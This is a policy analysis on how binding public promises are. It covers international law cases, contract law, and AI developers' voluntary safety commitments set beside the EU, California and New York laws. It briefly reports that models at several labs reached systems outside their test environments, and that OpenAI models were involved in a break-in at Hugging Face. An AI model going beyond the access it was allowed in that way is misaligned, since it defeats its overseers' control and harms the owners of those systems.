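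The Court found by 12 votes to 2 that it had no jurisdiction. It ruled only that Turkey had not given an immediate and unconditional promise to let Greece sue alone, and declined to decide whether the communiqué had any other legal effect.

Qatar had more success with a document that looked just as informal. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of their talks in Doha on a dispute over islands, shoals and sea borders. The text opens with "The following was agreed". It gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to mediate, after which the parties could take the matter to the Court, as Qatar did that July.

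Bahrain argued that the minutes only recorded a negotiation. Its foreign minister said he had never thought he was making a legally binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution barred him from making one about territory that took effect on signature. In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994), the Court rejected this argument by 15 votes to 1. The judges held that the minutes "enumerate the commitments to which the Parties have consented" rather than just summarising a discussion. They saw no need to examine what the minister had privately intended, because having signed such a text, he could not later say he had meant only a "statement recording a political understanding". Qatar had waited six months to register the minutes with the UN, but late registration doesn't affect whether an agreement is valid.

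The minutes were binding but not very precise. The two sides disagreed about whether the Arabic text allowed either to sue alone or required both to go to court together. The International Court of Justice decided that question in Qatar's favour the following year, by 10 votes to 5.

Intention therefore counts only if a reader can find it in the wording and the circumstances. The document's title matters little, as two more recent cases confirm.

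In 2009 Kenya and Somalia signed a memorandum of understanding, a record of shared intentions that governments usually word to avoid binding themselves. This one contained a clause on its entry into force, and Kenya registered it with the UN as a treaty. Somalia took almost five years to protest. In *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean (Somalia v. Kenya)* (2017), the International Court of Justice held that the memorandum was a treaty, but the duty at the centre of the case was slight. The memorandum provided that the sea border "shall be agreed" between the two countries, which the judges interpreted as requiring them to negotiate in good faith but not necessarily to reach an agreement.

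The opposite happened to the "Bata Convention", which Gabon's and Equatorial Guinea's presidents supposedly signed in 1974. It had the title of a treaty and clauses that ceded territory and drew a border. Gabon registered it in 2004, and the UN published it in its treaty series. In *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), the Court held that it was not a treaty. Some clauses seemed to make the main undertakings depend on further agreements, which the two countries never concluded. From 1979 to 2003, they held several rounds of talks on questions the convention had supposedly settled, and neither side mentioned the convention.

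The International Court of Justice gave the parties' later conduct great weight in this case and hardly any in Qatar's, probably because the texts differed. The Doha minutes were clear about what the ministers had accepted, so Qatar's delay in registering them could not undo that. The Bata text was ambiguous, and the judges knew little about how it came to be signed, but they had decades of consistent conduct to consider. The Court observed that several indications that agree can be more decisive than any one of them alone.

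Governments can avoid most of this uncertainty by stating in the text that it is not legally binding. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on such texts. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reports that the Commission's drafting committee considers such a clause "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. Some members wanted to go further and presume that any text with the clause is non-binding. Others objected that governments could then put real obligations in the rest of the document and use the clause to avoid them. The committee also considered contradictory texts, such as those that disclaim legal force but provide for settling disputes. Some members also warned against concluding that a text is binding just because it lacks the clause.

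### When a state binds itself alone

A government can also take on a legal duty by announcing what it will do, without any agreement. The leading example is the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). Australia sued to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, and New Zealand brought a parallel case. France refused to appear in court.

While the case was under way, French officials began announcing that the atmospheric tests were ending. In June 1974 the president's office said France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series. In a diplomatic note, France told New Zealand that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events", which left room for exceptions. The president told a press conference in July that he had made it clear this round would be the last. In October the defence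 minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had left out the phrase "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

The International Court of Justice held that a state is bound by a public undertaking if it intends to be bound, even if it gets nothing in return and no other state accepts the offer. The undertaking can be spoken or written. Courts should interpret such statements restrictively, because they limit the state's own freedom. Australia's attorney-general had told the Senate in September 1974, "In legal terms, Australia has nothing." But the Court found that France had told the whole world it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests, and that other states were entitled to rely on this. Since Australia had wanted an end to the tests, the Court found nothing left to decide and closed the case by nine votes to six.

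This reasoning is open to doubt. France had never accepted that it had a legal duty to stop, and the country that stood to benefit didn't think it had received a promise. The finding also meant the Court didn't have to decide the harder question of whether the tests were lawful. According to *Word Made Law*, a legal commentary on the judgment, a decision against the nuclear powers "might well have been ignored". There was reason to think so, because in June 1973 the Court had issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia, and France began a new series the following month.

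France kept its word and held no atmospheric tests after 1974. The case doesn't make every ministerial announcement binding, because France's promise came from a head of state, concerned one specific act, and addressed the demand before the Court. The Court was stricter in 1986, when Burkina Faso relied on a remark by Mali's president to a press agency about their common border. It found no intention to be bound, since the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement if they had wanted one.

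Even a clear legal duty may be hard to enforce between states. The Court can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction in some form, which is why Greece lost before the judges had considered the seabed. If the loser refuses to comply, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

### When a public promise binds a company

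A company can make a contract with people it has never met. English law students learn this from an advertisement for the carbolic smoke ball, a device sold to prevent influenza. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company offered £100 to anyone who used the ball three times daily for two weeks and still caught the disease. It added that it had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank, "shewing our sincerity in the matter". Mrs Carlill bought a ball, used it as directed, caught influenza and asked for her £100, but the company refused to pay.

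The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company argued that its advertisement was too vague, was addressed to nobody in particular and was "mere puff", sales talk that nobody takes seriously. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided in December 1892 and reported in 1893. The judges found a "distinct promise", reasoning that the company had deposited money to show that its offer was more than puff. Lawyers call the result a unilateral contract. The Australian Contract Law website explains that the company made an offer to the world, and that Mrs Carlill accepted it by doing what the advertisement asked.

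The test was again objective. The University of London's *A Classic Case Reviewed (Contract Law)* (2014) explains that one of the judges asked what a reasonable person would believe on reading the advertisement, not what the company had meant by it. Much the same rule applied to Bahrain's foreign minister a century later.

But most public promises by companies don't ask anyone to do anything, unlike the smoke ball advertisement. In English law, a promise becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, such as money or an act that the promisor requested. Mrs Carlill had used the smoke ball for two weeks, as the advertisement asked. If a manufacturer announces that it will test its products more carefully, readers have given nothing in return, so they can't sue for breach of contract.

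Laws against deception can apply to some of these promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011, for example, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The order added a legal duty that the FTC could enforce to a promise Facebook had written itself. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

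Under European Union law, a company may be misleading consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks that code in a way that could affect what the average consumer decides to buy. This rule covers only firm, verifiable commitments, which gives companies a reason to phrase their promises as aspirations.

Investors have similar protection, with similar gaps. American securities law forbids a company from deceiving investors by announcing a plan it doesn't intend to carry out, but a company that sincerely announces a plan and changes its mind a year later usually hasn't deceived anyone. A 1995 American statute also shields forecasts and plans from many private lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. In both fields the law forbids misleading people rather than breaking promises, so a company can often stay within the law by openly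 announcing that it has dropped a promise.

A legislature can make a promise binding by writing it into law. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about its service becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. Lawmakers can also legislate on a single promise. In 1998 the European carmakers' association undertook to cut the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The average that year was still above 150 grams. In 2009 the EU adopted a regulation that set a limit of 130 grams and charged every manufacturer that exceeded its own target.

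### The case for promises that do not bind

Even if binding promises are stronger, governments choose to make non-binding ones partly for speed and wide participation, as the summit declarations showed. Participants can also revise a non-binding text without reopening a treaty. Bodies that often have no power to make treaties, such as ministries and cities, can still make non-binding agreements. Fife gives the example of sister-city agreements.

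A text without legal force can be as detailed as a treaty. A report to the International Law Commission quotes the observation that states make "even very detailed agreements" that they intend to have only political effect. States can also combine binding and nonbinding text in one agreement. The security agreement that the United States and Ukraine signed in June 2024 has an annex that, by its own terms, creates no rights or obligations.

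Non-binding texts may gain legal force later. In 1988 a committee of central bankers and supervisors in Basel recommended that international banks hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The committee had no power to impose this, but national regulators wrote the figure into their own rules, and it eventually applied in almost every country with international banks. A treaty might have taken much longer and covered fewer countries.

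Concern for reputation may also be enough to make a government or company keep a public promise, because others will be less willing to rely on its next promise if it breaks this one. This argument has a good deal of truth, especially for parties that expect to deal with each other for many years, as bank supervisors do.

A promise holds only if other people notice a breach and penalize the promisor for it. They can't notice a breach if the promise is too vague to break or if only the promisor has the facts. When many governments promise something together and don't divide up the work, no single government has clearly failed. People may also notice a breach and not punish it. The European carmakers had given an exact figure, and officials published the average emissions every year, so anyone could see that the industry was falling behind, but it still missed the target. Critics of voluntary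 promises add that, for a decade, the promise was a reason not to pass a law.

### Why people believe some promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people make promises that others will believe. One of his examples is a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go. The victim promises not to go to the police, but both know he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free, so the kidnapper can't rely on the promise even if it is sincere. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime, or to commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then risk releasing him, because he can expose the crime if the victim talks.

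The victim gains by giving someone else the power to hurt him. Schelling made the same point about the law. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because others couldn't rely on its word.

A promise is credible, on this account, if breaking it would cost the promisor more than keeping it. A little arithmetic shows how this depends on discovery. Let *G* be what the promisor gains by breaking the promise, *L* what it loses if others find out, and *p* the probability that they do. A promisor who cares only about these sums will keep the promise if

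*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose a company could save $10 million by skipping a test it has promised to run, but would lose $40 million in business if its customers found out. It will run the test only if the chance of discovery, *p*, is above 25%. At 10%, the expected loss from skipping the test is $4 million, which is less than the $10 million saved. An outside inspector would raise *p*. A contract with a penalty clause would raise the loss if discovered, *L*, and so would a deposit that a third party holds and pays out if the company breaks its promise.

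A legal duty is one way to make a promise credible, but it works only to the extent that someone is likely to enforce it. Money already spent can also make a promise credible. A company that has paid for half a factory has a strong reason to finish it, even without a contract, because stopping would waste most of that money. Schelling also suggested dividing a large promise into a series of small ones. Each side then risks little at any one step, and a party that cheats early loses what it could have gained from later steps.

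The sums can also change after a company makes a promise. It may promise a careful test when *G* is small because it has no close rival. If a competitor is later about to release a similar product, the delay for testing could lose the company the market. Even if the company was sincere and its promise was credible at the start, the promise may not be credible a year later.

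## How binding the safety commitments of companies and states are

Since May 2024 the leading AI developers have made voluntary commitments in Seoul, New Delhi and Washington, and in the autumn of 2026 several of them helped draft a set of principles in Britain. None of these texts is legally binding. Over roughly the same period, the European Union, California and New York adopted laws on some of the same subjects, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty for signature. The voluntary texts are sometimes more demanding than the laws, so a binding commitment doesn't necessarily require more than a voluntary one.

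### Seoul: thresholds and a promise to stop

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They "undertake" to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit, a little under nine months later. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It lists the document as "proposed" but not yet enacted, a label that doesn't fit because the text was never going to be enacted.

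The companies say they "will" assess the risks of their models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain what they intend to do if a model reaches one. They "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

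That last promise is stronger than anything in the other voluntary texts discussed here. It covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose competitor goes ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and may continue with a model if it judges the remaining risk low enough. A company that sets a very high threshold or overestimates its safeguards can therefore keep the promise without ever stopping development or release. A note to the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not specify who should make that assessment.

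It is also hard to say to whom the companies owe these commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced them, but only the companies made them. The companies should share some details that they can't publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments. They should also tell the public how they carry out the commitments, unless they judge that disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In the last paragraph of the commitments, they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

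The text has no provisions for a breach. The companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. This is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it lets a company replace an inconvenient promise with an easier one and still comply.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the main weakness. The most important parts of a framework are where a company sets its thresholds and whether its safeguards are good enough, and both are hard to specify in a general pledge. The post raises the concern that a company could publish a basically meaningless framework without people noticing. Another complaint is that the text doesn't mention internal deployment, in which a developer uses an unreleased model itself, for instance to do AI research. This is only partly fair, because the promise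 not to "develop" would cover a dangerous model even if it were never released. But the companies did not promise a separate check when they start relying on a model internally.

Even supporters of the pledge expected laws to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, hoped it would lay the foundation for domestic rules. But when a reporter for Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* asked the UK technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

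Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened and the frameworks were due.

### New Delhi: usage data and language tests

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which 13 developers made in February 2026, consist of promises to publish anonymised usage data and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages. An outsider can check the first promise by looking for the data, though a company could keep it by publishing very little. The second is vaguer, because adding just fifty test questions in Marathi would count as strengthening testing in that language.

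The New Delhi commitments support the critics' complaint about missing risks such as loss of control because, unlike the Seoul text, they contain no threshold and no promise to stop. Language testing is somewhat relevant to safety, since safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in languages for which developers have little data, and a person looking for dangerous instructions can exploit the gap. But a commitment to language testing is not a rule about when to withhold a model. The New Delhi commitments didn't replace the Seoul ones, so a company that had agreed to both still had to keep both.

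Stuart Russell hoped that such promises would lead to binding agreements. There was already a precedent, because part of the Seoul pledge had become law in California seven weeks before the New Delhi summit. But legislators usually start from what companies have already accepted. A statute based on the New Delhi text would cover usage statistics and language tests, and legislators would have to find rules on loss of control elsewhere.

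### The White House accord

The agreement that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 goes by several names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the title under which Trump published it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Basu calls it Trump's AI "constitution". All three names refer to the same document, signed by the same companies at the same ceremony. Descriptions of its length differ because it has one page of text and another of signatures.

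"Super intelligence" also misleads readers who know the term from the AI safety literature, where it means a system far more capable than any human. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that Trump uses it for AI in general. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it already applies.

Lists of the six signatories differ on whether one of them is xAI or SpaceX. Mascellino, Duball, and Hiscott and Hendrycks all name xAI, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) names SpaceX instead, and so does the White House's list, as given in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Musk signed, and he runs both companies. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so the first three sources name the business that builds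 the models and the other two name its owner. The accord gives nobody a right to sue either company, so the difference matters less than it would in a contract, where it could decide whom to sue.

According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into systems.
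- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

These commitments are more specific than most summit promises, and they address a known problem. Mascellino connects the passage on hacking to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached systems outside their test environments. In Duball's version of that passage, companies ensure that models do not access systems "in intended ways", presumably a slip for "unintended".

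Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation is not a legal duty, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Asked about the difficulty of policing such complex models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch wrongdoers. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission probably matters little, because Trump was talking about people who use AI to do harm, and the commission's powers don't depend on his mentioning it.

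#### What the December deadlines changed

On 3 December the government's AI task force and the companies added deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) describes the January item in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* as standards for the controls, which would take less work than putting every control into operation.

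LaCasse calls these "binding deadlines", but LaCasse's source, the news site Semafor, called them "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description. Semafor's wording is better because setting a date doesn't create a duty. A date does make a promise more precise, since on 1 January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

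The companies must hire their auditors by December, a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, so an auditor hired on time may not yet know what to audit against. A company could also meet the deadline by signing a contract for an audit that starts much later. That contract would be legally binding, but only between the company and the auditor. In Mascellino's description, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. No law sets what the accord's auditors must examine or makes the companies publish the results, and such laws are largely why investors can rely on audits of a company's accounts.

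### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. After further private talks, he and the companies set out principles for human-centred AI at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies involved.

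Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the headings of the ten principles, including "AI must serve human beings and the environment" and that AI "should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". The verbs are strong, but their subject is AI, which can't owe anyone anything. No heading begins with a company. LaCasse, summarising the same passage, writes that developers "will build" AI models that are safe, honest and transparent, which turns a view about what AI ought to be like into a promise by particular companies.

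It isn't even clear that anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the announcement by the charity that ran the talks, mentions only "participants" from the companies, who "contributed to the development" of the text. George Osborne, speaking for OpenAI, said that "we welcome" the principles, which doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI agreed to follow them.

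The principles are almost certainly not binding, though LaCasse considers this unclear. The Ditchley Foundation writes that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system", and offers them as values and limits "against which we might judge our choices". Thesis9 found no penalties and no body that checks compliance.

The detail under the headings is more useful. The accountability principle says people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about their health, education or treatment by the courts. A journalist could hold a company to that, at least by embarrassing it. The text also discusses investment, which is unusual for a document of this kind. It warns that data centres built without involving local communities, or at the expense of the environment, may be politically or environmentally unsustainable, but it attaches no conditions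 to any actual project.

Russell welcomed these principles too, this time with more impatience. In remarks to the BBC, quoted in part by Thesis9, he argued that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. He also complained that governments try to attract AI firms with incentives while the firms warn about their own products.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

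The first of the binding texts is the AI Act, an EU regulation that applies directly to companies in every member state. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. In general, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training, with some exemptions for open-source models.

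Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The articles use "shall" for these duties, and the Commission's AI Office receives the notifications and reports.

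The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the closest any of these laws comes to enforcing the Seoul promise not to deploy. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, and did not change these dates.

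The details of how to "assess and mitigate" are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must write a framework for managing systemic risks, including loss of control and help with biological weapons, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. They may go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This repeats the central promise from Seoul, and the company is again the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable.

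Signing the code is voluntary. Most of the large Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The code still has legal weight because signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Act also binds companies that refuse to sign, but they have to show compliance in some other way and may face more questions. Meta therefore has a legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, even though it rejected the document that explains how.

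### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the European figure, and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Because affiliates count, the revenue test gives the same result whether a model belongs to xAI or to SpaceX.

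Such a developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk roughly as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

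New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. In early 2026 they dropped the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act still differs from California's law in giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and in creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

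Neither California nor New York therefore prohibits a developer from releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous. New York's legislators voted for such a rule but later gave it up. California's SB 53, as signed, doesn't require an outside audit, although the six companies promised Trump one in the non-binding White House accord.

Congress could also override the state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a proposal by Trump's staff for a federal law that would pre-empt state AI laws and create no new regulator. As of July 2026 it had not been enacted, and Duball described Congress as at an impasse in the autumn. The state statutes bind the companies until Congress acts or a court strikes them down, and a company cannot end its obligations simply by changing its mind.

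### A treaty on human rights

All of this concerns companies. Governments have promised each other much less. The only treaty covered in this section, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, was made outside the summits. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and it let other countries take part. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign.

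Each party to the convention "shall adopt or maintain" measures to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must include remedies for people whose rights a system violates and ways to assess risks. Parties must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The duties are firmest when public authorities, or companies acting on their behalf, use AI. For the rest of the private sector, a government can apply the same rules or choose other measures that serve the treaty's purpose. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

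Signing the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence does not bind a state to the duties in it. Until it decides whether to ratify, a state that has signed must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. The convention takes effect about three months after five states have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025 it was still short of five ratifications. The convention provides for no fines or special court. Once it is in force, the parties report to a conference of their own representatives and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

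The convention is strongest in cases such as a welfare office using AI to refuse benefits, where it would give people grounds to demand an explanation and an appeal. It is not the binding counterpart of Bletchley or Seoul, because it contains no threshold for frontier models and no rule about catastrophic risk. A government could comply with every article while a company in its territory trained a model that no one could control.

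### From a pledge to a statute

The Seoul commitments and SB 53 both include a duty to publish a safety framework, so comparing them shows what the law added. An imaginary developer has annual revenue of $2 billion and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It agreed to the Seoul text in 2024 and published a framework in January 2025, promising to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon and to withhold any model that scored above a set limit. In the spring of 2026 a competitor is about to release a similar product, and the developer considers skipping the test.

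Under the Seoul commitments alone, a company that doesn't want to run a promised test can skip it and keep quiet, in which case outsiders may never find out. It can also rewrite its framework first and publish its reasons, as the text allows, or withdraw from the commitments altogether. Journalists and researchers may criticise it for any of these, and some customers may leave, but no official has the power to act on the broken pledge itself.

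SB 53 changes its position in these ways:

- The developer no longer has a choice about having a framework. A "large frontier developer" must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, whether or not it went to Seoul. Its competitor has the same duty if it is large enough, which removes one excuse.
- The statute lists subjects that the framework has to cover. They include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The last of these fills a gap that the writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had complained about.
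- Skipping the test is now a violation of state law, because the developer said in its own framework that it would run it.
- It can still rewrite the framework, but after a material change it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the document at least once a year.
- It may not make false or misleading statements about its compliance. Keeping quiet about the skipped test while claiming to follow the framework would be a second violation.
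- Employees who work on assessing these risks have legal protection if they report a danger or a violation, so the secret is harder to keep.

The legislature required each company to describe its own rules, and the words "comply with" make those rules enforceable against it. The law doesn't define a safe model or specify which tests a developer has to run. If the developer in the example has promised to withhold a model above a certain score, that promise has legal force for as long as it remains in the framework. The Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model therefore becomes binding under Californian law only if a company chooses to include it in its framework.

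SB 53 requires a company to follow its safety framework, so each promise the company adds gives it another way to break the law. A cautious legal department will notice that a vague framework is safer than an exact one. The law limits this temptation by listing what the framework must describe, but a company can still describe its approach to thresholds in rather general language. Before the law, a developer might have promised a demanding test because it risked little by doing so. Supporters of SB 53 can answer that the public learns more from a modest framework that a company has to follow than from an ambitious one that it can ignore. That seems right up to a point, though it would be a poor result if every framework became modest.

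Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer or neighbour who learns of the skipped test can do no more than send a complaint. People harmed by an AI system have to rely on other laws. For example, after OpenAI's models were involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, lawyers brought a class action against OpenAI. Duball reports that the suit alleges a violation of California's computer fraud statute.

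The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company of this size. A developer that saves $10 million by skipping a test, as in the earlier example, would still be $9 million ahead after paying it once. The fine alone would not make the promise credible, even if violations were certain to be discovered. A lawsuit by the state of California would also expose internal documents and worry customers and investors, and a company planning to sell shares would have to disclose it. The statute probably works more through these effects than through the fine.

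In Europe the same developer would face a much larger fine but a weaker duty to publish. No article of the AI Act requires a public safety framework. A company that has signed the code gives the full document to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The EU therefore relies more on officials, who can demand to see the information behind the framework, while California relies more on people who read the published version. A large developer that sells in both places has to satisfy both sets of rules. The December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already compares the companies' frameworks with the European code and SB 53.

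### The texts compared

| Text and legal force | Who owes what | Main dates | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments; voluntary | 16 companies, later 20: set thresholds, publish a safety framework, do not develop or deploy if risk stays above a threshold | Frameworks due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | The companies themselves; outsiders "if at all" | Nothing in the text; criticism |
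| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments; voluntary | 13 developers: publish anonymised usage data, strengthen testing in under-represented languages | Announced February 2026 | Anyone who reads what they publish | No legal penalty; criticism |
| White House accord; voluntary, "morally binding" | 6 companies: internal controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Teams and auditors by 31 December 2026; control standards and board committees by 31 January 2027 | Auditors whom the companies hire, reporting to their boards | No stated consequence |
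| Dumfries House Principles; voluntary | No named debtor; companies helped to draft them | Published 4 December 2026 | Nobody | No penalty; critics can quote the text |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; binding | Providers: documentation; above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, also testing, risk mitigation, security and incident reports | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
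| EU code of practice; voluntary, but evidence of compliance with the Act | Signatories to the safety chapter: write a framework, give it to the AI Office, proceed only if systemic risk is acceptable | Published July 2025 | The AI Office | No separate fine; the Commission can enforce the Act |
| California SB 53; binding | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $500 million in revenue: publish and follow a framework, report on new models and incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
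| New York RAISE Act; binding from its effective date | Large developers: much the same as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Council of Europe convention; binding on states that ratify, once in force | States: measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used | Opened September 2024; needs five ratifications | A conference of the parties | Negotiation between states; no fine |

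## How firm an investment announcement is, and how the totals are added up

Investment pledges vary in firmness as much as safety commitments do. A company that "plans" to spend $10 billion may only hope to, or it may already have signed contracts that would be very expensive to cancel. Ministers tend to add up both kinds at face value.

### From an ambition to money spent

The money for a large data centre becomes firmer in stages, roughly in this order:

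| Stage | What the company has done | Who could enforce it | Where an outsider can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ambition | Named a sum it hopes to spend | Nobody, though investors can sue if the company deceived them | Press releases, ministers' speeches |
| Memorandum of understanding | Signed a record of shared intentions with a government or partner | Usually nobody | Announcements; the text itself is rarely public |
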